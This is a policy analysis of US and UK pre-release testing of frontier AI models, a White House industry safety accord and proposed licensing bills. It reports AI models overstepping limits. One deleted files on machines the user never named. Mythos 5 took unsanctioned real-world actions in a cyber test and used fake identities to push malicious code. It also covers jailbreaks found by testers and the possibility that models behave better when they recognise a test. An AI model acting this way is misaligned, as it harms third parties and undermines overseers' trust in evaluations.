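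The government's stated reasons concerned misuse of the model, but OpenAI had also found that Sol exceeded its users' instructions more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others and deleted files there, which may have destroyed unsaved work. Limiting the first customers to approved companies does little about this kind of fault, because it can harm trustworthy customers as easily as others. It is unclear whether CAISI examined this problem.

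### Altman's objection to the government choosing customers

In late June, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post). After the launch, he told CNBC that government testing was good as long as it was "understandable, fair, quick". He compared AI to air travel, where passengers want to assume that someone has done the safety work.

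OpenAI argued that the June arrangement should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including foreign partners and those defending computer systems against attack. Altman told staff that he wanted a more sustainable approach for future releases.

CAISI could have tested GPT-5.6 without the government choosing its customers, either before any outside company had the model or while OpenAI gave it to partners of its own choice. Unlike testing, a government list of approved customers lets officials favor their friends by giving them a better tool than their competitors have. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan point out that the system had no published criteria and no way to appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute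 warned in Tom's Hardware that unexplained interventions would make companies release new models more slowly.

Still, the government may know things about a customer that a developer does not. For example, officials had suspected one of Anthropic's Mythos customers of ties to China, which a developer might not discover on its own. This justifies letting officials object to a particular company on security grounds, but not requiring their approval for every customer. If the government published its grounds for objecting, OpenAI could choose its own partners and officials could still block a dangerous choice.

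The objection is also somewhat at odds with OpenAI's promise in early June to comply with the executive order, which asks developers to "collaborate" with the government in choosing trusted partners. But collaboration does not have to mean that the government approves every name, and Quartz (2026) judged that the government-curated list went beyond the voluntary framework.

### How OpenAI's treatment compared with Anthropic's

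| | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the public launch | Three days after the launch |
| Legal form | Request from two White House offices | License requirement backed by criminal and civil penalties |
| Duration | 13 days from preview to public launch | 18 days from the order to its withdrawal |
| Access on June 26 | About 20 companies | More than 100 organizations, for Mythos 5 only |
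| Disclosure | "Many changes", with no list of changes or partners | Four public commitments and details of a new classifier; specific terms unpublished |
| Main cost | A later start for a new product | Two products withdrawn from customers, and a standing threat of new controls |

The government treated weaknesses in the two companies' safeguards very differently. A narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted an order that took two models off the market. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with the government's support, although UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more.

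Several factors may explain the difference. OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, which the testers had found using inside information. GPT-5.6 was probably less capable than Mythos 5. OpenAI had also given officials time to examine the model and had agreed to wait, while Anthropic would not promise to withdraw a product it had already launched. Officials have not said which factors mattered, so political favor is also a possible explanation.

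OpenAI's cooperation spared its customers a sudden shutdown and the government some trouble. The NSA was testing Mythos when Anthropic cut off access in June, according to Tech Brew. But the public learned less from the cooperative process. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic named the legal provisions he relied on, and a customer could challenge the first letter in court. OpenAI received only an informal request, so its customers had no order to challenge, and the White House could later deny that it had given or withheld permission.

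### GPT-6 Astra and other later launches

Altman expected the review of OpenAI's next model to be "much smoother". That model, GPT-6 Astra, came out on September 3, 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. OpenAI says that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

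This time the known delay came from OpenAI itself. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the Critical level. OpenAI strengthened its protections against both misuse and harmful actions by the model, and required an alignment test before its employees could use Astra. According to OpenAI, it had also paused a large training run, which it restarted on August 28 once new security requirements were in place.

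OpenAI again used a staged release for Astra. Organizations in its Daybreak program got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI evidently did not object to limiting access in itself, and a company-run program fits Altman's view that the developer should choose the customers. It is unclear whether officials had any say in which organizations got access first.

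It is also unclear whether the government reviewed Astra before launch, or for how long. A full 30-day window before the Daybreak release would have opened on August 4, the day OpenAI and other companies first read the finished framework at the White House. Officials and OpenAI would have had to start using the new procedure that same day, unless they had begun informally earlier.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about its own tests. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that the absence of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

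Less is known about reviews of other companies' models. Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* reports that Google and xAI have had testing agreements with CAISI since May. CAISI could have tested Google's Gemini 4 and xAI's Grok 4.5 before their release, but it is unclear whether it did. Google also allows only defenders it has vetted to use Flash Cyber, a specialized cybersecurity model, so the three leading American developers all restrict some hacking abilities in similar ways.

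After Grok 4.5's release, FAR.AI found that its safeguards could be broken with few resources. Either CAISI tested the model before release and this serious weakness remained, or having an agreement with the center did not guarantee a review. Meta was not among the companies that signed in May, and by late June it was under pressure to submit its models too, according to Tech Brew.

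## The request to test in the United States before Britain

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

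OpenAI and Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request covered these models.

### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

Anthropic had already left out the British testers once that month, when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards on September 1 for approved partners in Project Glasswing. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that similar American organizations got access. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that the company was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners.

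OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra that week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). British testers therefore had access to OpenAI's most dangerous model but not Anthropic's.

The date of the White House's first request is not publicly known. Some later reports give the request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but the model launched 23 days before Politico's story. Officials may have asked Anthropic privately in August, or Anthropic may have withheld it on its own initiative after the export controls in June. A senior administration official told Politico that US-first testing "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI's work on Astra fits that account only if American testers had already examined the model.

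The companies did not comment publicly. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites a Politico report that they did not object, and also reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organizations should not interfere in the development of American models. Britain's Cabinet Office had responded to the Mythos 5.1 news by saying that UK AISI continued to work closely with its partners, including Anthropic.

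Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, meanwhile lobbied Washington privately. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision and that UK AISI could again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

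Neither government has published the terms. UK AISI may now get models at the same time as American testers, or it may still get them later, but after a shorter wait than before. By early December, no new request of this kind had become public.

### What UK AISI did with early access in 2026

UK AISI attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and tested GPT-5.6 before its public release. In one of its clearest published results, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attacks on a simulated corporate network, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally capable, Fisher's exact test gives about a 3.5% chance of a gap at least that large in Sol's favor. The result is good evidence of an improvement, but more runs would have measured its size better, though they would have taken more time.

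Early access had the most direct effect on safeguards, because OpenAI could work on UK AISI's reported jailbreaks before GPT-5.6 reached the public.

In July, after Mythos 5's release, UK AISI gave the model a capture-the-flag challenge with safeguards off and internet access on. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI reviewed 122 runs across several models and found such actions in 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Apparently, only one of the 79 runs by other models included such actions.

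In one run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities and used them to press a volunteer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to approve malicious code. The volunteer did not accept the code. UK AISI acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behavior, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

The two organizations published separate reports on the incident on October 23. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Newer models may be better trained, or they may more often recognize when they are being tested, in which case they might behave worse in ordinary use. If only Anthropic had investigated, the public might not have known that the question was open.

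### What the order of testing changes

The main effect is on the time left for the second tester. Take again a company that plans to give a covered frontier model to trusted partners on March 31, 2027, and to the public on April 28. The US government gets access on March 1, the earliest date under Executive Order 14409:

| Arrangement | UK AISI gets the model | Days before partners | Days before the public |
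|---|---|---|---|
| Both test at once | March 1 | 30 | 58 |
| Britain starts after a 14-day US test | March 15 | 16 | 44 |
| Britain starts after the full 30 days | March 31 | 0 | 28 |
| Britain waits for the public launch | April 28 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, UK AISI would still have four weeks before the public launch, enough time for one of its standard tests and some fixes. But if the company released the model to everyone on March 31, British testers would get it on the same day as the public, including criminals.

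The American timetable may also have no fixed end. Officials told Politico that they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and unlike a test, that work is never quite finished.

One advantage of testing second is that the first tester's findings may already have led to fixes. The second tester can then check whether the fixes work and examine a version closer to the one users will get. If the two test at the same time, they may both spend their first week on the same jailbreak.

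This advantage disappears if the developer has no time to act before launch. After launch, it can still adjust a safety classifier, which is separate from the model, within days. But if UK AISI found a fault in the model's behavior, such as a tendency to deceive people, the developer might have to retrain the model while customers were using it.

A late start for the second body could make a serious flaw more likely to go unnoticed, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each body had a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw in a month, and one body's success did not depend on the other's, the chance that at least one would find it would be 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84). If a late start cut the second body's chance to 30%, the joint chance would fall to 72%. Two teams with similar methods would gain less from working together because they would tend to miss the same flaws, so Britain's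 contribution is most valuable where its methods differ from the NSA's.

#### Sharing results

The two institutes shared results in 2024, but it is unclear how much they share now. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026) reported in August that the metrics and reporting requirements of the new American framework were undisclosed.

If the NSA classifies its results, a developer may be unable to tell UK AISI what the agency found, and British testers would have to start again with less time. The NSA has shared intelligence with GCHQ, its British counterpart, for decades and could send it the results. That would help British defenders, but UK AISI could not publish what it learned through GCHQ.

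#### If the two governments disagree

No public document sets out what happens if the two reviews reach different conclusions. If American testers found a model's safeguards adequate and UK AISI then found a universal jailbreak, the developer would decide whether to delay the launch. UK AISI could warn British ministries and banks, but it could not stop the launch, even in Britain.

If UK AISI is satisfied but American officials are not, the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement and shut British users out. Its June order even cut off UK AISI in the middle of an evaluation. Unlike Britain, which can only report its concerns, the US government can act on its concerns in both countries.

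Some disagreements would come from differences in method. One body might test a version with safeguards and the other a version without them, or one might let the model work for much longer. The testers would have to compare their set-ups to tell whether the results really conflict, and they can't do that if one set-up is classified.

### The American case for going first

The official who spoke to Politico said the reason was "because they're American companies". Nationality alone is a weak reason, because the models will also reach British users and attackers.

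A better argument is that sharing a model cannot be undone. The NSA needs to run its classified tests to learn what a model can do, and if a foreign body already has the model by then, officials can no longer decide that it is too sensitive to share. Each additional organization that holds a version without safeguards is also another place from which it could leak or cause damage. UK AISI's July test, in which agents acted on the live internet, gives this worry some basis, though the White House is not known to have cited it.

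Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping models from British testers removes only a small part of the risk of a leak.

The request also fits the administration's wider effort to decide who gets powerful models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval of their partner lists under a program called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Because the administration vets American banks before they get a model, it was unlikely to exempt a foreign government.

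These reasons support a short head start for American hacking tests. They give much less support for keeping UK AISI from testing a finished product's safeguards, which it can do without learning anything about the NSA's methods.

### The British case for parallel access

Britain's best argument is that someone outside the US government should check the results. American officials want their country's AI companies to succeed, and CAISI now works more closely with the White House. UK AISI is much better funded than CAISI and publishes more. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) puts its technical staff at more than a hundred experts. A US-first rule can therefore give the better-funded and more open tester less time.

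Britain also has systems to defend. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). No public evidence links that attack to an unreleased model. But if a new model can find flaws in software that both countries use, giving only the United States a month to make repairs before a worldwide launch leaves British hospitals and ministries exposed.

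Early testing would only partly solve this problem. UK AISI can measure how dangerous a model is, but other people have to repair the vulnerable systems. To do that, British defenders would need to use the model themselves as trusted partners, as American banks do. The British government plans to use frontier AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks, so it needs access for both testing and defence.

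### What Britain could do

UK AISI had no legal right to any of these models, so it could not appeal against the request or sue Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.1. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which administers export controls. This gave developers a clear reason to favour the US government when the two governments' wishes conflicted. UK AISI regained access because a minister lobbied for it, and a different White House official could take it away again.

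An agreement with Washington is the most direct remedy. The two governments' 2024 agreement to cooperate did not prevent the request, so a new one would need specific terms. It could guarantee UK AISI a minimum number of days to test models before any launch, and require each side to share findings about serious flaws and give written notice before suspending the other's access. Some British testers with the necessary clearance could join the classified work. The White House could still withdraw, but it would have to break a public promise, and a private request would no longer be enough.

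Burnham wants a broader agreement, a G20 deal in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, calls on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Even if every G20 member accepted that principle, it would not settle which country's testers get a model first.

Parliament could also make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Developers would then have a reason to resist the next American request, since complying would shut them out of the British market. But the law could not override a US export control. A developer subject to both would probably launch in Britain late or not at all, leaving British defenders without the tools they need. The law would work best against an informal request like the one in September, because Washington would have to issue a formal order to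 overcome it.

Narayan said on October 12 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, but would not give UK AISI a right to test models. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling that month to agree on how far its rules should go.

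Without a law or an agreement, UK AISI can still buy ordinary access to a model after its public launch and try to break its safeguards. It could not test Mythos 5.1 this way, because Anthropic never put that model on general sale, and it could not run capability tests that require the developer to switch the safeguards off.

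## The September 2026 company accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, five days after news broke of the White House's request about British testers, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. The accord is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).

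The accord concerns how companies check their own work. By early December, members of Congress had made three proposals to give a federal regulator power over frontier models. One would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model.

### The four layers

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

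- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
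- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks manage risk in much the same way, but they also have government examiners who can demand records and order changes, and the accord provides for no equivalent.

Its most useful feature is that the first layer covers training as well as deployment, and hacking by the model itself as well as misuse by people. It is therefore better suited to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in than the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 or Anthropic's June promises to the Commerce Department.

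The accord does less to keep the government informed. Reports go no further than the board committee. None of the four layers requires a company to tell officials about an incident or a dangerous capability, to give them a model before release, or to postpone a launch.

The outside checks partly repeat the industry's 2023 promises to the Biden White House, but the internal checking team and the board committee go beyond those promises.

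The committee might have helped at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that the company had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. Executives would have found those warnings harder to ignore if independent directors had received them too. But a committee is less independent when its members can easily be removed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who oppose him have little protection.

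### A promise without an enforcer

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump said companies should police themselves, and told reporters that it was "very hard" for anyone to come in and examine such complex models. That view is hard to reconcile with the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders being able to judge whether a company's controls work.

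Such a promise can still have practical effects. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so each will have to explain itself to rivals who know the subject well. A company that advertised an independent auditor it did not have could also face a complaint for deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission usually brings such cases, but Duball noted that Trump left it out when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with bad actors.

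The White House also has leverage outside the accord. Since June, every signatory has known that Commerce can restrict a model by private letter. But officials can respond to a breach only if they learn of it, and the accord does not require anyone to tell them.

These pressures work best against an obvious breach, and most breaches would not be obvious. A company could hire an auditor for two weeks, show it only documents, and claim to have complied.

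Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the signatories acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, though Duball wrote that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Both could be true if the administration prefers rules it can write and withdraw without Congress.

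In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

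The administration has since set a deadline for one of the four layers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That is 93 days after the signing. The deadline will make it easier to see which companies have hired an auditor, but not how much the auditor may examine or what happens to its findings.

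### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two signatories gave outsiders internal access that autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the nonprofit METR now had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

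OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

An early METR report shows how much redactions can matter. On November 5, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Because METR's staff saw that evidence, their estimate deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but other experts cannot check it.

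It is unclear whether either company counts these arrangements toward the accord's third layer. The accord probably does not fully explain Anthropic's arrangement, because the company was already preparing test transcripts for METR in August and Dario Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing in June.

Both companies also chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the signing, objects to this practice. It points out that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by developers or vendors they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. Evaluators with that support could publish unwelcome results without risking their income, but only a law could give them access without the developer's permission.

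### How Congress came back to licensing

OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before federal officials became more worried about overregulation. The idea returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria. The Department of Energy would have run the tests, which included attacks on the models and third-party evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

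In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a milder measure, the FRONTIER Act, which would mainly require developers to disclose what they were doing. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The count includes the original training run and any later substantial modification, so a company that used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to modify it would exceed the threshold.

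A threshold like this is easy to apply, because a developer knows how much computing it has used before anyone tests the model. But it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A developer that found a training method twice as efficient could build the same model with 0.55 × 10²⁶ operations and have no obligations under the bill. By contrast, the NSA's threshold under Executive Order 14409 measures what a model can do, at least in hacking, but nobody knows the result until late in development.

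The July bill based developers' duties on their size. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis, every frontier developer would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. A third tier covered the largest developers. The bill would also have given the government an emergency power and overridden state law in three areas.

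Pressure for something stronger grew after the summer's break-ins. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for laws and executive action against catastrophic risks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

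### The three proposals of December 2026

Members of Congress had drafted three proposals by December 4. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she said they were still talking. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, following an outline they released on November 19.

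All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the July and September drafts. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
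| What a developer needs before release | No general approval | Approval of the model | A model that meets government safety standards |
| How the government can stop a model | Power to block dangerous models | Refusing approval | Order from the commerce secretary |
| Party of the sponsors | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic and Republican |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still go further than the accord, since a company could not ignore an order to hold back a dangerous model. But without a standard, the regulator and the company might argue about what "dangerous" means, as Anthropic and the administration did in June.

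MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues argue that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. This fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch but not the law, since the administration's executive order disclaims mandatory licensing.

SAFE would cover more of the companies' internal activity than either of the others. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer's employees could use it, so reviews would also cover models that never go on sale. A company would have to maintain a safety framework and report incidents, and it could face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors say the emergency power is targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and they promise due process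 for developers.

The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to forbid AI research that runs without people. Neither the accord nor the testing agreements give CAISI powers nearly this broad. A limit on capability growth could stop a developer from building a model that a pre-release review would assess for safety only once it was finished.

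Finally, SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The law on this is unsettled. In a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot use its models' autonomy as a defense. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A clear liability rule would give companies a reason to prevent accidents without requiring officials to test models. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

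SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart. At that pace, a developer could launch nine more models before those measures took effect.

### One launch under a promise and under a license

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on April 28, 2027. In early April, its tests show that the model can break into software many banks use. The safeguards stop most attempts but not all.

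If the developer follows the accord, the staff who run its internal controls report the test result to management. The internal checking team confirms that the staff ran the test properly. The external auditor, looking at the whole system, finds that the company's monitoring failed to record a tenth of the model's activity. Both findings reach the board committee, which tells management to fix the problems. Management replies that the repairs will take until May 19, that a rival is about to launch a similar model, and that the company will launch on April 28 and finish the repairs afterwards.

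The committee can object, and under the accord it should make sure the company fixes the problems, but the company's own rules determine whether it can delay the launch. Government officials may not know about the problems or the objection. If the company launches anyway and criminals use the model against a bank, the company will have broken a promise, but punishing it will require some other law.

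Under MONITOR, the developer could not launch until the regulator approved the model. An independent verification organization would examine the model, and the regulator would presumably rely heavily on its findings. If the regulator wanted the repairs first, the launch would move to May 19. The rival would face the same requirement, so management would have less reason to hurry. Launching without approval would break the law even if no one misused the model.

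The developer would lose three weeks of sales under the license. The banks can't repair the flaw in their software unless they know about it, so if a regulator delayed the launch without alerting them, they would be just as exposed on May 19, except that the model's safeguards would be better.

If the verification organization misses the fault and an outside researcher discovers it in June, when customers depend on the model, the situation would resemble the one after Amazon's report on Fable 5. A regulator with the power to suspend an approval could order the model off the market, but it would have to decide whether one jailbreak justifies doing so, how long the developer has for repairs, and whether existing customers may keep using the model in the meantime. Commerce answered none of these questions in advance in 2026. A licensing law would be a real improvement on the June letters only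 if it made the regulator answer these questions beforehand.

### Equal treatment, known rules and a right of appeal

Supporters of binding review want it to cover every developer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies a promising idea but argued that requiring them at all companies would take legislation. The accord covers only the six companies that signed it. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

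Equal treatment also matters among companies that do cooperate. If a statute had applied one standard to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, officials would have had to explain why they treated the two launches so differently. But no American law can treat all developers alike, because people can download a Chinese open-weight model whether or not its developer has a license.

Maloy argued for SAFE by calling for clear rules and an outside check. She said companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Jacobs added that Americans' safety should not depend on a company's promise. Both were arguing for restraints on developers, but clear rules would also restrain officials. Developers now have to guess what will satisfy the White House, and they have little recourse if they guess wrong.

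A right of appeal would be the hardest of these benefits to secure, because officials would probably keep some test results classified and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. An appeal against a secret finding would still be better than none, since the regulator would have to give a judge its reasons in writing.

### Delay, capacity, China and large companies

David Sacks objected even to a voluntary review, partly because of the delay. A license could cause longer delays than the 30-day window, because a company cannot simply launch when the time runs out. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the developer can plan around a fixed date, but an overworked regulator may let dangerous models through. Counting it as refusal gives the public more protection, but the developer may wait for months through no fault of its own.

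This makes the government's capacity the central practical question. In early 2026, companies released six frontier models in three months. At that pace, one team that needed 30 days for each review would face 180 days of work about every 90 days. Two teams could just keep up if launches were evenly spaced, but OpenAI and Anthropic released three models on September 22 alone. SAFE would require still more staff because it would also cover models that companies use only internally.

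MONITOR and FRONTIER try to avoid the problem by relying on independent verification organizations, which could hire faster and pay better than a federal agency. But if developers choose and pay these organizations, they have a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists wants its clearinghouse to solve this conflict of interest. SAFE's government evaluators would not depend on developers for money, but they would need protection from political pressure.

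All three proposals put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The department imposed the June export controls, and its AI testing staff have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News. A licensing office would give a president more power than a voluntary program does to punish one developer or protect another. Supporters can answer that Lutnick already used such power without a licensing law, but that is convincing only if the law also limits what the secretary may consider and protects the evaluators' jobs.

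Trump's worry about losing the American lead over China applies more to limits on capabilities than to launch delays. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 implied a lead of about six months. Delaying every American launch by a month would shorten the lead in publicly released models by about a month, but the loss would not grow with each new model if developers kept working during the reviews. SAFE's power to limit the growth of capabilities could slow the research itself. Its supporters would have to argue either that an uncontrolled system is a greater danger than a narrower lead, or that China would accept similar limits.

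Sacks and other critics also fear that regulation will entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and long reviews. *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, responds that the July bill focuses on companies with substantial research spending and would spare smaller ones "unnecessary federal red tape". The bill's threshold of $1 billion over three years is about $28 million a month, far more than most startups spend. A company approaching that threshold would still have to prepare for an annual audit, but it could read the requirements in advance, unlike those in the White House's unpublished framework.

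House Speaker Mike Johnson raised a different objection on the day of the accord. He said technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete, and that agreement on legislation was elusive. A law that specified today's tests would become outdated. SAFE's sponsors try to avoid this by letting the regulator set and revise the standards, but that gives more discretion to the officials whom critics distrust.

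Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so the proposals have better prospects than they did in September. But a bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto, and by early December only one Republican had sponsored or cosponsored any of the three.

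## Duties fixed by law in US states, the European Union and China

While Congress considers its bills, large AI developers already have legal duties in three US states, the European Union and China. Only China requires official clearance before a launch. The American and European laws mostly require developers to test their own models, disclose the results and report accidents.

### What developers must publish in three states

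California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later modifications (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they use outside testers and how they protect the model from theft. Developers set the danger thresholds and choose the safeguards themselves, but they must follow their own framework, and the state can fine them if they don't.

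The developer must also publish a transparency report before or at release. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An ordinary system card can satisfy this duty. Because the report may appear on launch day, officials might not learn the results before the public does.

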